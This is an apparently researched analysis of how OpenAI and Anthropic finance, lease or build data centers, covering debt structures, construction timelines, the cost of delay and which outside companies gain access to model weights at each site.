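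The lender charges a higher interest rate for this risk. Suppose it sees a 4% chance each year that the lab will stop paying, and expects to recover half of its money by selling the chips. Its average loss is 2% a year, so it has to add at least two percentage points to the rate to break even. It will probably add more, because old chips lose value quickly and a failing AI industry would push their price down further.

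A lease can make the loan safer without changing the lab's finances. For example, Epoch AI explains that the company that leases TPUs to Anthropic can offer lenders clearly defined payments and equipment to lend against. The lenders also release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the delivered equipment is worth.

A guarantor lowers the rate further. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when Google sells more TPUs, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then pays any remaining shortfall, reportedly up to $29 billion. The investors divided the $34.5 billion of debt into three parts.

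| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The gap between A2 and B is 2.75 percentage points. Broadcom's promise explains only part of it, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors.

A lab that borrowed $26 billion for a gigawatt of machines and repaid it in equal yearly payments over five years would pay about $6.1 billion a year at 5.75% interest, and $6.6 billion at 8.5%. The higher rate would add about $2.3 billion over the five years.

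The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. Fluidstack's future rent is meant to repay the debt, and Google has promised to back that rent. The borrowing comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the full construction cost, so lenders are probably paying for most of the construction. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suspects that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

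In the March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh describes labs that get their computing through large cloud companies as "effectively renting" those companies' financial strength. Financing is harder for a lab without such a partner, and OpenAI's attempt to finance its own sites failed. But suppliers offer this financial support to sell their own products. A lab that needs Broadcom's guarantee to afford its machines will run TPUs, so it must trust Google's chip designers.

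### How long each route takes

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, estimates how long a 100-megawatt site in the United States takes to start running, and adds another year for it to reach full power. A gigawatt site would probably take longer.

| Route | Time until the first machines run | Main cause of delay |
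|---|---|---|
| New site with its own generators | About 18 months | Turbines and air permits |
| New site on the grid | About 30 months | Grid connection and transformers |
| Lease of a building already under construction | Whatever is left of the builder's schedule | The same, but the builder started earlier |
| Existing cloud capacity | As soon as the provider can free the machines | Other customers |

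The estimates leave out the early work of finding land and getting permission to use it. After that, the usual obstacle is power. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and GE Vernova says its turbines are sold out through 2028.

Leasing can save a lab time because the developer may have joined the queue for power years before the lab wanted the site, although a leased building is no faster to construct than an owned one. Leasing from several developers also lets a lab build at several sites at once.

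xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known fast case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that xAI reportedly built it in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. But xAI put the machines in a former appliance factory, so it didn't need to construct a building, and the first stage had about 100,000 GPUs, which need something like 150 megawatts. The company also used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the site unrepresentative for these last two reasons. A lab that wants a gigawatt on empty land can't expect to repeat the 122 days.

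For larger sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that reaching one gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from when workers begin to clear the land or build. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus II. These times also omit the search for a site and much of the wait for power.

Construction at the Abilene site of OpenAI's Stargate project started fast and then fell behind schedule. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. During their first winter, power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time. Crusoe planned to complete the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they still weren't running in June. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that the site may not have full power until mid-2027.

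Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time. The campus relied on the grid and passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Neither lab owned its site, so the comparison is mainly between the builders and their power sources. It suggests that an experienced cloud company with a grid connection can add capacity faster than a newer developer that builds its own power plant. A lab building its first data center would have less experience than either.

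Permitting can also delay on-site power. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site. Regulators have also repeatedly refused an air permit for the engines that would power Nebius's data center for Microsoft in New Jersey.

### What 18 months of waiting costs

Suppose a lab can rent one gigawatt of capacity in 6 months or open its own gigawatt in 24. If it waits for its own, it loses the use of one gigawatt for 18 months, or 18 gigawatt-months. The loss in dollars depends on what a gigawatt-month is worth.

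| Basis for the value | Value of a gigawatt-month | Loss over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI services, low estimate | $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion | $13 billion to $16 billion |
| Rental income from a new site at full capacity | About $2 billion | $36 billion |
| What short-term customers pay | About $3.3 billion | $60 billion |

The low estimate comes from occamedge, in *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*. The middle one scales up the nearly $200 million a month that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for a 100-megawatt site. The high one is based on a price of $40 billion a year that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has quoted. Collins (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that builders' disclosures support this price only for contracts of three to six months. Contracts of five years or longer pay roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

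Renting therefore costs more than the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates for owning. Suppose the lab needs the capacity for five years, starting in month 6. It can rent for all 60 months, or own for the last 42. Owning would cost about $30 billion:

$8.5 billion × 42 ÷ 12 = $29.75 billion

Renting at $15 billion a year would cost $75 billion, about $45 billion more than owning. Roughly half of that is the markup during the 42 months when the lab could have used its own machines, and the rest is rent for the extra 18 months of capacity. Renting is better only if each of those 18 gigawatt-months is worth more than $45 billion ÷ 18, or $2.5 billion.

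| Yearly rent for one gigawatt | Cost of renting for five years | Extra cost compared with owning | Value of a gigawatt-month at which renting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $15 billion | $75 billion | $45 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $100 billion | $70 billion | $3.9 billion |

If a gigawatt-month is worth $2 billion, renting is better than waiting to build only at the lowest rent. If it is worth the $3.3 billion that short-term customers pay, renting is also better at a rent of $15 billion a year. If it is worth less than $1 billion, the low estimate, waiting to build is better.

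This calculation somewhat favors owning. A young lab pays more to borrow than the cloud company in Epoch AI's model. If the lab's chips last only three years, owning costs more than the cheapest long rental. The lab would also have to be sure of opening on time, because a year's delay would make it lose 30 gigawatt-months instead of 18.

Sources also disagree about whether delay destroys revenue or only postpones it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mostly assume revenue is postponed, and estimate that a one-year delay costs about $550 million for 100 megawatts, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. At that rate, an 18-month delay would cost a one-gigawatt site about $8 billion, less than any loss in the first table. Their assumption may fit a company that rents out machines, but a lab competing to release the best model could lose customers permanently, and it would have less computing power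 for developing the next model.

A lab can also rent while it builds. But a five-year contract continues after the lab's own site opens, and a short contract costs up to four times as much per month. A fast-growing lab would probably use both sites anyway, which would give it the capacity it wants but still require it to trust the cloud operator.

### A small site for the most sensitive models

The lab could instead rent 950 megawatts and build 50 megawatts for the models it most wants to protect. At Epoch AI's average price, the small site would cost $1.9 billion, 5% of the price of a full gigawatt. It would probably cost more per megawatt to run. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's model of yearly costs, which covered a 100-megawatt site with older servers, the cost was $10.8 million per megawatt. At that rate, 50 megawatts would cost $540 million a year.

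If the small site takes 24 months and the lab rents nothing in its place, the lab loses 0.9 gigawatt-months instead of 18. Even at the highest value in the table, that loss is worth $3 billion instead of $60 billion. A 50-megawatt site is also easier to power, so it might open sooner.

Fifty megawatts could run about 350 racks, or 25,000 accelerators, at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of about 142 kilowatts per rack. That is more than the 16,384 GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3. This capacity should be enough to test an unreleased model, use it for internal research and host the service that manages the lab's encryption keys.

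A 50-megawatt site is too small to train a frontier model at a competitive speed. A run that takes three months on a full gigawatt would take about five years there. The lab would therefore still train its largest models on rented machines, where the operator might be able to copy them. The small site can fully protect only the smaller models that the lab trains there. If a model was trained on a rented cluster, the site protects only later changes to it, such as additional training that gives it a dangerous skill.

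### The cost of security and staff

There is no public estimate of how much the SL5 draft's rules on shielding, entrances and separate networks would add to the cost of a data center. But most of these rules apply to the building, which is the cheaper part of a data center. If they raised construction costs by 25%, a gigawatt would cost $3 billion more, raising the total by about 8%. Even doubling the construction cost of a 50-megawatt site would add only $600 million. Shielded racks and accelerators with special security features would cost extra.

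Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay would cost about $178 million for 100 megawatts, or roughly $1.8 billion for a gigawatt, which equals a 15% increase in construction costs. Vetting workers could easily take three months, since OpenAI's Abilene site had around 3,000 of them in July 2025. The lab can avoid some of the delay by vetting workers while it waits for a grid connection.

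A new operator also has to hire electricians, cooling engineers, technicians, guards and administrators for every shift. If a gigawatt site needed 300 people at $150,000 each, they would cost $45 million a year, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure for the site's total yearly cost. At a smaller site, staff costs fall less than machine costs, because a guard post takes 168 hours of work a week whether it protects a 50-megawatt hall or a 500-megawatt one. Ten such posts would need 42 full-time workers, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

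Finding these people in time is harder than paying them. The lab has to hire most of them before the site opens so that they can learn to run it. If a shortage of technicians delayed a gigawatt site by one month, the lab would lose about $600 million, as much as 13 years of their pay. A lab facing such a delay would be tempted to shorten its background checks, which would weaken the protection the site was meant to provide.

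## How OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen

OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to a company with its own cloud, so they have to choose whether to build or rent each new site. Both have tried to get their own data centers, but by late 2026 they had mostly signed leases on sites that other companies own and run.

### OpenAI's search for its own sites

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. That month, OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500 billion in US data centers. The partners planned 20 sites but argued for months over who would control them, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

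OpenAI also wanted sites it could build itself. *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article based on reporting by The Information, describes how employees searched the country for sites that could each support 800 to 1,200 megawatts. Executives considered turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. But OpenAI would have had to pay a large premium to borrow on its own. Lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

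In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts* (2025)). In September, they chose three sites in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest. Oracle would finance the sites and oversee their construction (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Crusoe built the data center at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle leases and operates it (w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026)).

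OpenAI's weak credit therefore changed whom it had to trust. Lenders wanted Oracle on the lease because of its finances, but Oracle also runs the Abilene site, so its engineers may be able to reach OpenAI's weights. OpenAI still rents from Microsoft too, as well as from CoreWeave and Amazon.

### The compromise in Milam County

OpenAI hoped that a site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first data center it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. In September and October 2025, OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan to negotiate with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son.

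OpenAI and SoftBank announced a compromise in January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, the SoftBank company that would build and operate the site. OpenAI signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease and supplied the design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the result a "fast, reliable way to scale compute" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's control of the design covers the racks, cooling, power equipment, and connections between accelerators. OpenAI could use it to keep the building's control systems off the server network or to leave space for shielding. But design control doesn't let OpenAI choose the night-shift technicians, and its investment in SB Energy doesn't automatically let it do so either.

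According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI would operate the data center, but OpenAI announced that SB Energy would. OpenAI's announcement is the better evidence, though it may refer only to operating the building.

### OpenAI's turn to leasing

During 2026, OpenAI largely stopped trying to own data centers with its Stargate partners. One person involved told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had "sidelined" them, and OpenAI described Stargate as an umbrella term for its computing strategy. It also paused a British project, blaming regulation and energy costs. The UK's AI minister said that only OpenAI's access to financing had changed.

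OpenAI had planned to rent data center capacity in Narvik, Norway, directly from Nscale, which developed the site. Microsoft took over the lease instead, and OpenAI will rent the capacity from Microsoft, so it may now have to trust both companies. One source told the *Financial Times* that Microsoft was the more creditworthy tenant, so credit again seems to be why OpenAI is renting through another company.

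### Who will own the Georgia campus

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was "designing and developing" a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Effingham County, Georgia. An OpenAI affiliate, Octans GA LLC, owns at least the land. It bought about 1,440 acres that month for $773.6 million, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026).

The land accounts for less than 3% of the more than $30 billion that OpenAI expects to spend, excluding chips. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists financing and the "operating model" among the things the company still has to work out. Sachin Katti, who leads its computing strategy, said OpenAI was looking for partners to help finance and build the campus and might run some operations itself (金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026)). A partner could therefore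 still own the buildings, the machines or both. OpenAI could also sell the land to a developer and lease it back.

Opponents have asked a judge to void OpenAI's purchase of the land, alleging that the county's development authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026)). The county has also postponed its decision on the site plan, according to a headline in the Effingham Herald.

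OpenAI is leading the project to build more cheaply and quickly, which Katti said it had learned to do from two or three generations of data centers. It plans to publish a standard design, including the hardware and network architecture, for others to use. Publication would let outside engineers find flaws in the design, but it would also let spies find them and learn roughly what each room contains. OpenAI can limit this risk by omitting the details of its locks, cameras and network settings.

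The campus would have about 400 permanent jobs when it opens in 2028 and 1,000 by 2032. If OpenAI runs everything itself, it will have to vet all these people. If it hires an operator, it could end up with a contractor that logs in to the servers every day. In both cases it still depends on Georgia Power, which may cut its deliveries by up to 1,000 megawatts, almost a third of the total, when demand is high.

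### The Ohio lease

Less than four weeks after the Georgia announcement, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for about 8 gigawatts of IT power. SB Energy will own and operate the campus. OpenAI said it needed the capacity to train frontier models and meet growing demand for its products. It will start paying for each part only when SB Energy completes it.

NVIDIA has an unusually large role in Ohio. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026), it has also agreed to cover losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody replaces it. The campus will use only NVIDIA's AI hardware, so OpenAI can't switch to another chip designer there. NVIDIA will also work with OpenAI on the campus's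 design, testing and commissioning. OpenAI would have to trust NVIDIA's chips anyway, but here NVIDIA's engineers may also help set up the machines.

The US Department of Energy controls part of the land, which once held a uranium plant. As with any landlord, a lab must trust the department mainly to keep the site available, unless the department's staff can enter the server halls.

The table shows how each step affected the parties OpenAI has to trust.

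| Step | Who owns the site | Who operates it | Reason given or reported | Effect on trusted parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, 2025 | A landlord, with Oracle as tenant | Oracle | Better terms from lenders | Added Oracle and the landlord |
| Milam County, January 2026 | SB Energy | SB Energy, at least for the building | Speed and scale | Adds SB Energy |
| Narvik, 2026 | Nscale developed it; Microsoft leases it | Microsoft, Nscale or both | Microsoft's stronger credit | Adds Microsoft at a site where OpenAI would have dealt only with Nscale |
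| Georgia, July 2026 | An OpenAI affiliate owns the land; the rest is undecided | Undecided | Lower cost and faster construction | Could avoid an outside operator if OpenAI runs the servers |
| Ohio, August 2026 | SB Energy, partly on government-controlled land | SB Energy, at least for the building | Training and customer demand | Gives SB Energy a second site and NVIDIA a larger role |

Georgia is the only site in the table where OpenAI might avoid an outside operator altogether.

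### Anthropic's first sites outside the cloud

Before November 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon's and Google's clouds. That month, it added Microsoft and announced a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack for data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called this the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through cloud partners.

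Fluidstack leases the land and operates the sites, so "directly" didn't mean that Anthropic would own the buildings or manage them alone. These sites could still prevent Amazon's and Microsoft's administrators from accessing any model that Anthropic runs only there. Fluidstack's engineers may have the same kind of access as those administrators, but its executives have less reason to want the weights because Fluidstack doesn't sell a competing model.

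### Renting from SpaceX

In May 2026, Anthropic began renting from SpaceX, a competitor. The first agreements set a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower initial price, according to SpaceX's prospectus as Willison quotes it. Further deals followed until October. Together they are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the two agreements now in force will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose some of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May.

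Its replacements may not be ready by then. In November 2026, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Of this, $213.8 billion can still be terminated or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of that portion by the end of September 2027. One supplier, Lambda, has to secure a facility lease or lose $34.9 billion of Anthropic's business, so Lambda's landlord and lenders can affect whether Anthropic gets its machines.

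Anthropic has also paid a high price for quick access. In the third quarter of 2026, it received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, equal to about half of its total computing and infrastructure expense. It says this capacity costs significantly more than it would under longer contracts. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

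If most of the $5.0 billion did go to SpaceX, Anthropic paid extra to run its models on a competitor's machines. The deals add SpaceX's administrators, technicians and executives to the trusted computing base for any weights Anthropic puts on those machines. If Anthropic leaves, it will have about three months to move its work and make sure no copies of the weights remain.

### Theseus and Anthropic Direct

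In June 2026, Anthropic still planned to run its leased data centers itself, and its preliminary agreements covered more than a gigawatt, according to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*.

The plans Anthropic announced later rely more on partners. Theseus Infrastructure, its August venture with Macquarie and GIC, will operate the data centers it leases to Anthropic. Macquarie cites growing demand for Claude as the reason. It calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", or main tenant, so a site may also have other tenants.

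In its October prospectus, Anthropic described a broader program called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips itself instead of renting computing from a cloud company, and puts them in dedicated facilities that partners operate for it. The partners also find the land and power. The first of these facilities opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub.

Forlini reports that Anthropic wants the program to make it less dependent on competitors and expects "long-term economic advantages". Anthropic also wants the flexibility to reserve a building early and choose the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. It plans to use this cheaper, long-term capacity to replace some of the short-term computing it buys when demand is high.

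Anthropic doesn't necessarily own the chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an equipment lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees. Broadcom's legal ownership of the chips matters little for secrecy unless its engineers also administer them.

As with Fluidstack, it isn't clear whether the partners will also run the servers. If they manage only power, cooling and physical access, the June plan and the October program would be almost the same.

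| Arrangement | Who owns the site or machines | Who operates them | Reason given or apparent | Effect on trusted parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | The cloud companies and their landlords | The cloud companies | Access to computing and customers | Three competitors can reach the machines |
| Fluidstack, November 2025 | Landlords own the buildings | Fluidstack, perhaps with Anthropic | Capacity built for Anthropic's work | Adds Fluidstack and its landlords |
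| SpaceX, from May 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Capacity at short notice | Adds another competitor |
| Theseus, August 2026 | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Theseus, at least for the buildings | Demand for Claude | Adds Theseus's staff |
| Anthropic Direct, October 2026 | Partners and chip lessors | Partners on Anthropic's behalf | Lower cost and less dependence on competitors | Could keep competitors out of new sites, but adds contractors |

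### $482 million of property and $321.4 billion of leases

Anthropic's accounts show that it owns little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first six months of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Over the same period, the value of leases it had signed but not yet begun grew from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

The leases are about 667 times larger than the property spending, but that figure exaggerates the gap because the leases cover many years and the spending covers only six months. If Anthropic paid for the leases evenly over 20 years, the longest term it mentions for its data center and power agreements, it would still pay about $16 billion a year, roughly 17 times its yearly rate of property spending. Many of the leases are much shorter, so the true yearly ratio is probably higher.

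At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $482 million would buy a complete data center of about 13 megawatts. Some of the money presumably went to offices and other equipment, so Anthropic probably bought less computing capacity than that.

Anthropic has more freedom to choose between owning and leasing data centers than OpenAI had in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion of cash on hand, which could pay for about 3.4 gigawatts but would leave Anthropic nothing for its other commitments. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* suggests that both companies have another reason to lease, because they want to show investors high future profits and little debt before they go public.

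### More suppliers to trust

Both labs have added suppliers and kept their old ones. Anthropic went from two main cloud companies before November 2025 to at least five companies that run machines or buildings for it: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Fluidstack. It has also signed with Nscale and Lambda. OpenAI went from one exclusive cloud provider to at least four, and SB Energy's campuses are still to come.

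At the earlier example's 1% yearly risk per site, the total yearly risk would be 4.9% if five companies each held a copy of the weights, compared with 2.0% for two. The real increase depends on what Anthropic runs at each site. For example, it could use SpaceX's machines only for models it already sells through several clouds, and not for unreleased ones.

Having more suppliers makes Anthropic's service more reliable, because it can move work among chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. But secrecy requires it to trust the designer of every chip that runs a given model.

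### Whether security was a reason

Both labs' choices fit a shortage of computing power and money much better than a plan to trust fewer companies. If security had driven these decisions, both labs would probably have insisted on controlling the logins and staff, even at sites they didn't own. OpenAI spent months negotiating over ownership and design, then named SB Energy as the operator in Texas and Ohio. Anthropic rented from another competitor when it needed capacity quickly.

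OpenAI has not publicly given a security reason for the Texas, Georgia or Ohio projects, and Anthropic and its partners gave none for Theseus. The closest is a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use it to compete. That warning is about the confidentiality of business plans rather than the theft of model weights.

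The labs may have had security reasons that they didn't announce. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic as well as suppliers, so Anthropic would find it awkward to say publicly that it fears they will steal its models. Security terms could also be in contracts that outsiders can't read in full. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with its prospectus.

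Anthropic has since shown that it will give up some time for security. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

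A six-week delay is long enough to patch firmware, cancel old logins or reduce the number of people with access to the weights, but not to build a data center, which takes at least 18 months even for a 100-megawatt site. The delay can therefore improve security at the sites Anthropic already uses, but Anthropic would still depend on the companies that run them.

A small site for unreleased models would be a better sign that security drove the choice of data centers. The 50-megawatt site priced earlier would cost about $1.9 billion, or 1.5% of Anthropic's cash. Anthropic may already have such a site and prefer not to advertise it. If it doesn't, the purchase price probably isn't the main obstacle.
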